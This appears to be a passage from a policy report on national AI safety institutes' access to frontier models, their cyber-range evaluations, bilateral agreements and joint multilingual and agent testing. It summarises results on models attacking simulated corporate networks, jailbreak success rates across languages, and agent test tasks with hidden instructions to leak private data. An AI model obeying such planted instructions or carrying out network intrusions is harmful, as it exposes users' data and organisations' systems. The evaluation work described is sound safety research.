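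The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI also cover the use of AI in public services. This is awkward because a government that hopes to buy a company's products and attract its investment has more to lose from a dispute with it over testing.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and kept it from general release because of its hacking abilities. The British law firm Stephenson Harwood says AISI had early access. AISI had been running the same cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos directly with older systems.

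The first part of the evaluation was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

Challenges like these test one skill at a time, so AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are whole simulated networks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company that AISI estimated would take human experts 20 hours. Mythos Preview had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). It was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos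 Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so the failure shows little about its ability to attack industrial ones.

The test conditions were easier than those in most real companies, because nobody was defending the network and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access to them, and declined to say whether it could beat good defences. The sample was also small, since three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) that a newer version, which AISI tested in May, solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts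 and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, but no model had solved Cooling Tower before.

Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites the objection that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. That is a fair reason not to treat Mythos as unique, but it doesn't weaken AISI's finding, and the British government had more reason to worry if two companies had such a model.

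In February 2026, AISI shortened its estimated doubling time for AI cyber capabilities from eight months to 4.7. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even this faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026

In April AISI had written that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they would no longer distinguish between the best models. In response, it built Zero Energy, a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, checked the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices, and AISI did not plant a weak route for the models to find, although it had done so in earlier ranges.

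AISI tested three OpenAI models on it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished; an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, though it might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74 per cent, but even that rate would be worrying at this cost.

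The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so a member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would not get the same results. No security team was watching, so the test did not measure whether the models could avoid detection or do lasting damage. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users. AISI also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than it intended. They had no login details or internet connection, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after first getting into the network. In the next version, AISI will test the two starting points separately.

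The set-up error makes the break-in less impressive but hardly affects what the result shows about moving through a hardened network. AISI judged that the results support OpenAI's decision to put both Astra models in its "Critical" category. Confirmation from an outside tester is useful, although a company has little reason to overstate this kind of danger when the rating brings stricter safeguards. Finding a risk that the developer had rated too low would be better evidence of AISI's independence.

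The government used the findings straight away. The NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience, and *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026) describes the progress of frontier models as changing the risk calculation for all of them. AISI had expected the Zero Energy range to stay difficult for much longer. A range that a model solves every time cannot show how much better the next model is, so early access is less useful to AISI unless it has harder tests to run.

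### What the other three institutes can see

Much less is publicly known about what access the Canadian, Singaporean and Australian institutes have. The Canadian institute has a working relationship with Cohere, a Canadian developer, through a memorandum. Cohere's models are well short of the frontier, so testing them is more useful for giving staff experience than for alerting ministers to risks. Canada can also learn about the strongest American models through its October 2026 agreement to exchange more information with the UK. In April 2026, the British government had named Canada, along with France and Germany, as a "middle power" it wanted to work with on AI security. Reuters reported that the Mythos evaluation had made other countries keen to learn from AISI.

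The Australian institute can likewise receive information about new capabilities under its memorandum with the UK. Singapore also has a memorandum with the UK, but its testing has concentrated on models and applications that people can already use, which requires less from developers. A company might also hesitate to send a university laboratory an unreleased model without safeguards.

A partner's findings are a poor substitute for access to the model. If AISI tells the Australian government that a model can break into a hardened network, the government still does not know how well the model would do against the systems that Australian hospitals use.

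All three institutes can still test closed models after release through the public interface, and they can test open-weight models without needing permission. Testers who download an open-weight model can also try to remove its safeguards themselves. If open models stay four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, one with GPT-6 Astra's abilities should be available between about January and April 2027. Criminals will be able to download it too. For a country that cannot stop a release, early access mainly gives it time to warn people and fix systems, and a published British result provides some of that time even if that country has no early access itself.

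### How secure is AISI's access?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI's access "has been under threat". Events in 2026 mostly support this claim, though the threat came more from the US government than from the companies.

In June, the US imposed temporary export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that in effect banned foreign users. The administration then asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House would not publish its framework for vetting models before release, so allied governments could not read the rules that might delay their own testing.

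Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for US organisations only, and for the first time did not submit a model to AISI before release. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes the company as saying it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners as quickly as possible. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with Anthropic. AISI could use the publicly available Fable 5.1, but not Mythos 5.1, the version that would have shown what the model could do. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that week.

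On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day. According to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), a senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems first and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". This makes some sense, because if a model can find flaws in government computers, its home government will want to fix them before sharing the model, even with an ally. But the request reportedly covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had already launched on 22 September, as Kelly noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), so keeping them from British testers protected very little.

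The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access. That is correct if the count starts from the Politico report, but Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI's involvement almost six weeks before the reversal. A month after the reversal, AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, with the safeguards turned off.

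The arrangement recovered quickly, and OpenAI, at least, showed no wish to leave it. But AISI cannot rely on Washington's permission. An American official told Quartz (2026) that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies". That may be formally true, but a company that has just seen a rival lose its foreign customers to an export order will think hard before refusing a request from Washington.

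The share of major new models that AISI tested before release, in a version without safeguards, would be a good measure of how secure its access is. By that measure, its access was poor in September 2026 but good in November.

### A legal power or goodwill

Parliament could require developers to submit their models for testing. The simplest argument is that a company should not decide whether anyone checks its most dangerous product. A law could also set a minimum testing period and specify which version testers get. It would be fairer to developers that cooperate, since a company that gives AISI a week for testing may now fall a week behind a rival that gives no access. Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but thought they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures" (Tech Monitor, 2024). Politico's April 2024 report supports that view, because the lack of access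 it described was unrelated to an American export order.

Defenders of the voluntary system reply that it gets AISI more from companies than a law would. A court can order a company to hand over a model, but it cannot easily order engineers to say where they think the model is weak. If the testers' findings could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers would probably sit in on every conversation, and the company would give AISI only what the law required. The tests also change quickly. AISI went from asking chatbots questions in 2023 to simulating whole companies in 2026, and a statute written for the first kind of test might not have covered the second. A developer that found the British rules too demanding could also launch in the UK later than elsewhere.

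AISI's record shows that voluntary cooperation can produce deep access to models. Britain has not tried requiring access by law, so the record does not show that a law would have produced less. The American experience suggests that voluntary cooperation and legal powers can work together. The US government's vetting is officially voluntary, yet OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 soon after the government had used its legal powers against Anthropic. OpenAI had been talking to officials before that, so the threat of legal action may not have been decisive, but it probably helped.

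The strongest case is for a narrow law requiring developers to notify AISI before a frontier model goes on sale in the UK and to provide a version without safeguards for a fixed number of days. Companies and testers could still agree on anything beyond that. Such a law would deal with a developer that refuses for commercial reasons, but it would have done little in September 2026. An American company facing both a British statute and a conflicting request from the White House would most likely have delayed its British launch. To prevent a repeat, the UK needs an understanding with the US government about who tests first and how long the other has to wait.

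## Making agreements between two governments

In September 2026, the White House asked developers to keep new models from AISI. The UK and the US had already signed two memoranda of understanding about working together on AI testing, but neither specified which country tests first. The UK could not have enforced such a term, because the memoranda were not binding. The UK has made similar non-binding agreements with Canada, Singapore, Australia and Norway.

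### What a memorandum contains

Australia and Canada have a typical memorandum, and its full text is public. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) is between the two countries' industry departments and lists what their AI safety institutes may do together. The institutes may exchange information on risks and evaluations, research safeguards for advanced AI, study deepfakes, support common guidelines for testing and lend each other staff. All of these activities are optional, since the wording is that cooperation "may include" them.

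Most of the remaining text limits what either side can expect. The departments may not use the memorandum to share classified information, and they must get separate contracts if intellectual property questions arise. Each pays its own costs and need not spend anything extra. They settle disputes by talking and cannot take them to a court or tribunal. Although the memorandum is not binding, it asks for six months' notice from a department that wants to leave.

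Two clauses have deadlines. The departments were to name the responsible officials within 30 days and write a joint workplan within 180 days, by about the start of September 2026. A workplan matters more than the list of topics because it gives specific people tasks to complete.

Lawyers keep a memorandum of understanding non-binding mainly through its wording. *Australia’s practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments*, guidance from the Australian foreign ministry (DFAT), describes a memorandum as a political commitment that creates no legal rights or obligations. Officials write "will" where a treaty has "shall", and "participants" where it has "parties". The ministry's treaty lawyers check every draft before signature and remove any wording that sounds binding. *’Good’ or ‘bad’ practices on the types of provisions, terminology* (Hill, 2024) gives a nearly identical list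 of terms from British practice, but warns that some states also use the title "memorandum of understanding" for binding texts. Whether a text is binding depends on what the two sides intend. Both lists treat "agreement" as a treaty word, though government press offices use it freely for memoranda.

A government that ignores a memorandum faces no legal penalty, as with the Bletchley texts, but its partner can stop cooperating.

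### Why governments prefer it to a treaty

A memorandum is quicker to make than a treaty because it doesn't have to wait for Parliament. Before ratifying a treaty, the British government normally has to lay it before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and the House of Commons can delay it further. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, signed the first memorandum with the US on 1 April 2024 and informed Parliament on 16 April in a written statement, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (UK Parliament, 2024).

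A memorandum is also easy to change. Since April 2024 the British and American institutes have both changed their names and priorities, and AISI has moved to another department. A treaty on the same subject might have needed renegotiating after these changes, but two governments can amend a memorandum by exchanging letters. A court could also enforce little of this kind of cooperation, since it could order an institute to hand over a report but could hardly order its researchers to be helpful.

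Non-binding agreements, however, receive weaker scrutiny. When a member of Parliament asked for a list of those the government had made since July 2024, the Foreign Office minister Seema Malhotra replied that any department could negotiate them and that the Foreign Office kept no central list (Malhotra, 2026, *Treaties*). A House of Lords committee had already recommended a public registry of the significant ones, according to Wired-Gov's *Treaty scrutiny in Westminster*. In the later debate on the committee's report, a speaker for the committee objected that scrutiny depends on an agreement's form rather than its substance (Westminster Brief, *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)*). Ministers can therefore avoid scrutiny by making an agreement non-binding.

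This objection has limited force against the present AI memoranda, since few people would want Parliament to spend weeks on an exchange of testing methods. It would have much more force against an understanding with the US on who tests first. Parliament ought to see the text of such an understanding, because it would affect the security of both countries.

### The UK's agreements in order

The UK and the US signed the first of these agreements. According to the summary in the UK Government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, do research together, explore staff exchanges and share information about all their work. They also planned at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model, which is the only item an outsider can count. Information sharing was subject to national law and to "contracts", so AISI's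 promises of confidentiality to developers could limit what it shared.

A second agreement, the Technology Prosperity Deal, followed on 18 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit. It covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing, and one clause concerns the two institutes. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, the governments give the institutes "a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation" and list measurement, standards, knowledge of the most advanced models and exchanges of talent. The clause does not include a joint test. The White House's announcement, *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), described the partnership as strengthened and refocused.

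The 2025 technology deal also depended on progress in a separate trade agreement, and trade disagreements led the US to suspend the deal in December 2025. British officials blamed American demands for concessions in unrelated areas of trade, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025) mentioned British rules on food and industrial goods. Talks resumed in February 2026. Kirkwood's *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (2026) reported that the revival was still only partial by late October, with no agreement on Britain's digital services tax or its online safety rules.

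It was unwise to put AI testing in a package that a quarrel over food standards could stop. The damage was probably small, because the governments had specified that the deal would not affect existing agreements, so the 2024 memorandum still stood. The two institutes carried on testing together. But neither the deal nor the memorandum helped the UK in September 2026. That same week, Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) reported that the two defence ministries were setting up their own AI partnership, so the US was increasing its cooperation with the UK on military AI while holding back on testing.

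Canada came next, on 20 May 2024, six months before it had an institute. In the UK Government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), Donelan and Champagne promised to arrange secondments (temporary postings of staff to the other country) and the sharing of computing power. AISI would let the Canadians use part of its priority access to Britain's public AI computers for joint research. The two institutes also planned to work with the American one on "systemic AI safety", which means protecting the parts of society that come to depend on AI. The ministers described the partnership as a step towards a full memorandum.

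On 13 October 2026 the two governments renewed the partnership during a visit to London by Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. They traced it to the 2024 statement and a 2025 partnership on growth and innovation, but did not mention any memorandum on AI safety. Canada may therefore have a less formal arrangement than Australia, which signed with the UK two years later. This makes little practical difference, since neither form is binding.

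Singapore and the UK signed a memorandum of cooperation in London on 6 November 2024. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, and Peter Kyle agreed to work together on research and international standards, exchange information, and jointly develop safety tests that cover an AI system's whole life. According to Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, the memorandum also provides for frameworks on information sharing and intellectual property. The intellectual property framework is useful because Singapore's institute is part of a university, and it must be clear who owns a test that a university and a foreign government have built together. The ministry's account contains no deadlines or minimum number of tests. The memorandum adds to a digital trade agreement that took effect in 2022 and to five earlier memoranda under it.

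Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, and Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for science and technology, signed the Australian memorandum in Canberra on 25 May 2026. According to the UK Government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the two institutes will track how AI could be used in cyberattacks and to strengthen defences against them.

Narayan signed another agreement, with Norway, on 12 November 2026. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers much more than safety, including computing infrastructure and military AI. AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway, will share good practice on testing, and the two national cyber agencies will take part where it concerns cybersecurity. The wording is very loose even for a text of this kind, committing the ministers "to explore collaboration"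 in "potential areas", subject to available resources. They also agreed to look for ways in which British and Norwegian initiatives could reinforce each other, which is the most interesting part politically because Norway had launched the Call for Control seven weeks earlier without the UK among its first signatories.

### Canada and Australia, clause by clause

The renewed partnership with Canada and the memorandum with Australia are less than five months apart and cover similar subjects. The table compares the terms in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) with those in the British press release on the Australian memorandum and the Australian Government's overview.

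| | UK and Canada, October 2026 | UK and Australia, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, new risks and methods; lessons on making society more resilient | Information and expertise on new capabilities and risks; research findings |
| Evaluation | Exchange of methods; the institutes will explore coordinated evaluations | Exchange of good practice; joint research on testing and managing risks |
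| Staff exchange | The institutes will explore it | The memorandum "will also open the door" to it |
| Standards | Work on compatible AI security standards, and a search for priorities for common international ones | Work on international best practice for testing, and support for the Network |
| Sensitive material | "Appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting" | No channel in either government's account |

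Canada's terms are a little stronger on evaluation. Two institutes that coordinate their tests can divide the work on a new model or check each other's results, whereas institutes that only exchange good practice still test alone. But the governments have promised only to explore coordination, and Canada gained no right to see models that developers have made available to AISI.

The UK's agreements with Canada and Australia differ most clearly on standards. The UK and Canada want their standards to be compatible so that each can recognise security practices that follow the other's. A company that had secured its model to a British standard might then need to provide less evidence of its security in Canada. The UK and Australia limited themselves to testing practice, which suits Australia's institute because it was still hiring when they signed.

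On staff the two texts are about equal, and equally vague. A firmer clause would give a number of people and a starting date.

### Sensitive material, with and without the Five Eyes

If AISI finds a way of phrasing questions that gets a model to help with a pathogen, it cannot publish the method, but its partners need to know about it. Sharing it safely requires secure communications, recipients with security clearance and shared rules on who else may see the material.

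Canada and the UK can already share classified information through the Five Eyes. Under the October renewal, officials in both countries are to use this existing channel for AI. They had some practice, since the Five Eyes cyber agencies had issued a joint statement on AI risks that June. But the academics who do much of the Canadian institute's research mostly lack security clearance. A warning would reach the intelligence agencies and some officials in the ministry, who might be unable to tell the scientists best placed to act on it. Using the channel also does not release AISI from its promises to developers.

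Australia belongs to the Five Eyes too, so the empty cell in the table probably means little. Australia's memorandum with Canada excludes all classified material, although both countries are members. Civilian departments seem to write these agreements for ordinary scientific work and leave classified material to the intelligence agencies, which have their own arrangements.

Singapore has to set up each channel with the UK separately. The two governments have had a memorandum on cybersecurity since November 2021 and cooperate on it at both the operational and technical levels. On the day she signed the AI memorandum, Teo also signed one on security cooperation with the Home Office, in her second role at the home affairs ministry, according to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Signing of Memorandum of Understanding Between the United Kingdom Home Office* (2024). The UK could use either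 channel to warn Singapore about a model's hacking skills.

These routes are more limited than Canada's. A British official with an urgent finding has to think of Singapore and decide whether it is allowed to receive the material, while Canada and Australia are probably already on the distribution list. Singapore could improve its position by asking for a short annex to the AI memorandum that names a cleared contact on each side and lists the kinds of finding the UK will pass on. It has something to offer in return, because its testers work in Asian languages that AISI largely neglects.

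### Agreements without the UK

The other three countries have also made agreements that do not involve the UK. In June 2024, *US Singapore Shared Principles and Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence* (Singapore Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2024) set out Singapore's plans with the US. The two governments had compared risk frameworks in 2023, and now wanted to compare those for generative AI and explore cooperation on testing. Their institutes were "planning important collaborations", which the statement does not specify. That November, Singapore made an administrative arrangement with the European Union, according to the ministry's *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024). It makes sense for a state outside the large alliances to have a written agreement with each of the main rule-makers.

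Singapore's memorandum with Australia, which Teo and Husic signed on 16 December 2024, replaced one from 2020. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on cooperation on artificial intelligence between Australia and Singapore* (2024) is mostly about business, including trade missions, start-ups, skills and the sale of AI applications. Safety is one of several priority areas, and the governments intend to identify shared risks and study ways to reduce them. They also want their tools for evaluating AI governance to work together, which would spare companies from repeating similar checks.

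The Australia-Canada-India partnership is even more commercial. The three prime ministers launched it in November 2025 at the G20 summit in Johannesburg, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Agreement among the government of Australia, the government of Canada* stresses green energy and supply chains, including critical minerals. A July 2026 memorandum added detail. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding to support the Australia-Canada-India Technology* (2026) lists AI adoption, start-ups, exchanges on regulation and "AI risks and mitigations", along with semiconductors, robots and data centres. A joint working group will choose priorities. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Operationalizing the Australia–Canada–India Technology and Innovation Partnership* describes the partnership as part of a wider realignment in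 which Indo-Pacific countries are trying to reduce their strategic vulnerabilities. The partnership is a poor substitute for cooperation between testing institutes, but it lets Australia and Canada regularly discuss AI with India, a very large country that will use a lot of it.

Canada has been the most active of the four countries in 2026. Solomon and Norway's digital minister met in February and issued the *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (Government of Canada, 2026). Canada and Australia signed their memorandum in March, during a visit by Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister. *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement* (Khan, 2026) reported that the Canadian and South Korean institutes also signed a memorandum in July. Canada and Singapore seem to be the only pair among the four countries without a bilateral text on AI safety,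 though both belong to the Network.

These links reduce the dependence on AISI somewhat, but none of them replaces AISI. A Canadian official cannot learn from Australia what an unreleased model can do if neither country has had access to it.

### What the older agreements have delivered

A memorandum takes almost no effort to sign, so the number of memoranda is a poor measure of cooperation. Better evidence comes from three sources: people who have worked at the other institute, research that both sides paid for or wrote, and test results that they produced or published together. The UK's agreements from 2024 are old enough to judge by this evidence, but those with Australia and Norway are too recent.

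The UK and the US have been most successful at producing joint results. In December 2024 the AI Security Institute published an evaluation of OpenAI's o1 that it had carried out with its US counterpart before the model's release. This went further than the memorandum, in which they had planned to test a model that was already public. In the summer of 2026 the two institutes jointly assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found it less capable than the leading American models. This second test is stronger evidence of cooperation because it came after the suspension of the 2025 deal. Some of this work would have happened without the agreements, because each institute had its own dealings with OpenAI. The record on staff exchanges is weaker. The governments planned to explore them in 2024 and listed them as an aim again in 2025, which suggests that few people had moved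 in between.

The evidence of shared research is strongest for the UK and Canada. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research whose backers include the Canadian institute and CIFAR. The fund started in July 2025 with just over £15 million and had grown to £27 million by the time AISI announced its first 60 grants. Four Canadian projects joined it in February 2026 and will each receive up to C$165,000 a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). CIFAR's C$1 million (about £600,000) is small compared with the total, but it goes to named projects. AISI also lists the Australian institute as a funder.

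In 2024 the two governments undertook to put measures in place for secondments. In 2026 they were "exploring staff exchanges", which suggests that no scheme was running yet, and they gave no names or numbers. The renewal also contains nothing about the shared computing power, so outsiders cannot tell whether Canadian researchers ever used it.

It is hard to say what Singapore's memorandum with the UK has added. The two institutes have tested models together in the Network's joint exercises, but other countries also took part, and Singapore would have joined them without the memorandum. No joint paper or staff exchange is publicly tied to the memorandum. From 16 December 2026, Singapore and Australia can review whether to continue, amend or end their own agreement.

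Some cooperation may have taken place without leaving public evidence. Institutes may keep the names of seconded staff private for security reasons, and the most valuable exchanges may be ones they can never publish. Australia and Canada may also have finished the workplan they were due to complete by September, since they have no duty to release it. But governments could publish a yearly count of secondments and joint evaluations without revealing secrets, and a parliamentary committee could ask for one.

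## Testing models jointly

The UK's agreements with the US, Canada and Singapore all mention testing AI models together. In a joint testing exercise, several institutes evaluate the same models by a shared method and compare results. So far the institutes have mostly wanted to learn why two competent teams can test the same model and get different results, rather than which models are dangerous. This matters a lot to Canada, Singapore and Australia, because a government that relies on a foreign test has to know how much of the score comes from the model and how much from the testers' choices.

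### Why two institutes can get different answers

Translation can change what a prompt tests. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Singapore. An English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy", so it tested a milder request that sounded innocent. Differences in law can also affect a test. Canadian testers found a prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* that was meant to check whether a model would help with piracy. Copyright in the poem had expired in Canada in 2016, so the model had no reason to refuse a Canadian user.

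Tools matter when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task in several steps by running programs, reading files or sending messages. An agent with a broken tool looks less capable than it is. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined one hacking task in which the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py". This error directly caused four of ten attempts to fail.

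The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose a model solves a task 30 per cent of the time. One institute reports that average, while another gives the model ten attempts and counts the task as solved if any attempt succeeds, which happens 97 per cent of the time. Both figures are correct, but the average is more useful to a company that wants a reliable assistant, and the best of ten is more useful to a government worried about attackers, who can keep trying. In the same hacking tests, one model solved 45 of 79 tasks in some attempts but not in others.

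Human graders are slow and expensive, so institutes often use a second AI model to judge the answers. Vij and colleagues describe a prompt about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The tested model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what the test would need. The judge model accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning. The human graders rejected it because the detail still encouraged the user to go ahead. Human graders can also be inconsistent. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and sometimes a reviewer graded the same answer differently the second time.

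### The Network and its two names

On 21 May 2024, at the Seoul summit, the UK, Canada, Singapore, Australia, six other countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent on the science of AI safety. They wanted their institutes to work together and hoped to build an international network. All four countries are members of the resulting Network, along with the EU, France, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Kenya is also a member, although it did not sign the statement. Germany and Italy signed but did not become members.

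The US hosted the first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024 and became the first chair. The members adopted a mission statement with four areas of work: research, testing, guidance on how to interpret tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. They also presented a pilot test. They did not create a secretariat with its own powers or agree that a finding by one institute would bind another.

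Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name reflected the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a move towards rigorous and comparable methods.

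Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, report that the UK and US institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year, and that a draft document the reporters saw described a "re-focus" of the network's priorities. In this less flattering account, the governments were retreating from a subject that had become politically awkward, above all in Washington.

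The official account fits the Network's testing work well, since its exercises had concentrated on method from the start and the new name describes them more accurately. But the change was more than a correction. The British announcement contained a good deal about public trust and the adoption of AI, and very little about what might go wrong. The Network's later guidance has the same emphasis. The US had also skipped the exercise on agents in July 2025, then took part in the Network's first joint publication under the new name. Choosing a name that the Trump administration could accept may have helped to keep the US involved. Most frontier developers are based there, so its departure would have harmed the Network more than dropping a word from the name.

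### The pilot and the multilingual exercise

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the November 2024 pilot, which tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on whether it invented facts when working from a supplied text, and on its abilities in several languages. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compares the members' roles in all three of the Network's published exercises. It notes that the pilot's report gives results for Swahili and Yoruba but records no African role in the analysis.

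The multilingual exercise followed in February 2025, in parallel with one on cybersecurity. Singapore led it with help from Japan. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK also took part. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

The full English set had 699 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Testers translated only part of the set into some languages. In all, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore ran the models in every language on Moonshot, its open-source testing software, and a third AI model graded the answers. People in the participating institutes then graded the answers again in the languages they knew, and the human grade counted if the two differed.

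Human graders found one model's answers acceptable 85.1 per cent of the time on average and the other's 73.7 per cent. Vij and colleagues did not name the models in the results. Answers in other languages were usually a little less safe than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. The models did worst on jailbreaks. In Japan's own run of the tests, hidden or conflicting instructions got past one model's safeguards 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 per cent below the best other language for one model and about 14 per cent below for the other.

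The results on grading are probably more useful than the safety scores. Human and automated grades differed on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. The Japanese team looked closely at 400 answers from one model. People found 81 of them unacceptable, and the automated judge missed 40 of those, which was almost half of the unacceptable answers but only a tenth of the total. For the other model, it missed 19 of 30 unacceptable answers. The judge never rejected an answer that people had accepted, so all its mistakes made the models look safer than they were. An institute that reports only the overall rate of agreement would hide this bias.

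In Canada's analysis of Telugu, one model answered more than 75 per cent of the prompts in English, and many answers counted as harmless only because they were irrelevant to the question. A model can therefore get a good safety score because it doesn't understand a request for help with a crime, and it may become less safe as its Telugu improves.

Australia contributed the analysis of Mandarin, with technical help from CSIRO's Data61, the digital research arm of the national research agency. One of its examples shows how narrow a safeguard can be. Both models produced objections to taking revenge on drug buyers who had not paid, but not to selling the drugs.

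Small differences between languages in this exercise mean very little, because most results came from a single run, few people graded each language, and one person graded all the Telugu answers. The human graders could also see which model had written an answer and how the judge had graded it, which may have influenced them. Japan suggested hiding this information in future, and the institutes kept the judges' grades off the main grading sheet in their next exercise.

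### The exercise on AI agents

The institutes moved on to testing AI agents in July 2025, in the Network's largest exercise so far. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on cybersecurity. All the members except the US took part.

For Singapore's part of the testing, the testers prepared 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools in English and translated them into eight languages. They added Hindi to the list and dropped Cantonese and Malay. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others were innocent but contained a trap. For example, an agent might have to read a file with a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger, or post a set of messages, one of which contained a password. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks on subjects such as phishing and impersonation.

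Two models acted as agents. The larger, closed one passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average, from 33 to 57 per cent depending on the language. The smaller, open-weight one averaged about 23 per cent. Seah and colleagues note that both rates are well below those for conversation in the multilingual exercise, and cautiously suggest that agents are harder to make safe.

A pass rate of 46 per cent does not mean that the agent did something dangerous in the other 54 per cent of tasks, because an agent could also fail some innocent tasks by refusing them or being unable to work the tools. About 30 per cent of innocent tasks in English ended in failures of execution. The French team recommended reporting each type of task separately because a single score that combines dangerous behaviour with failure to carry out a task is hard to use.

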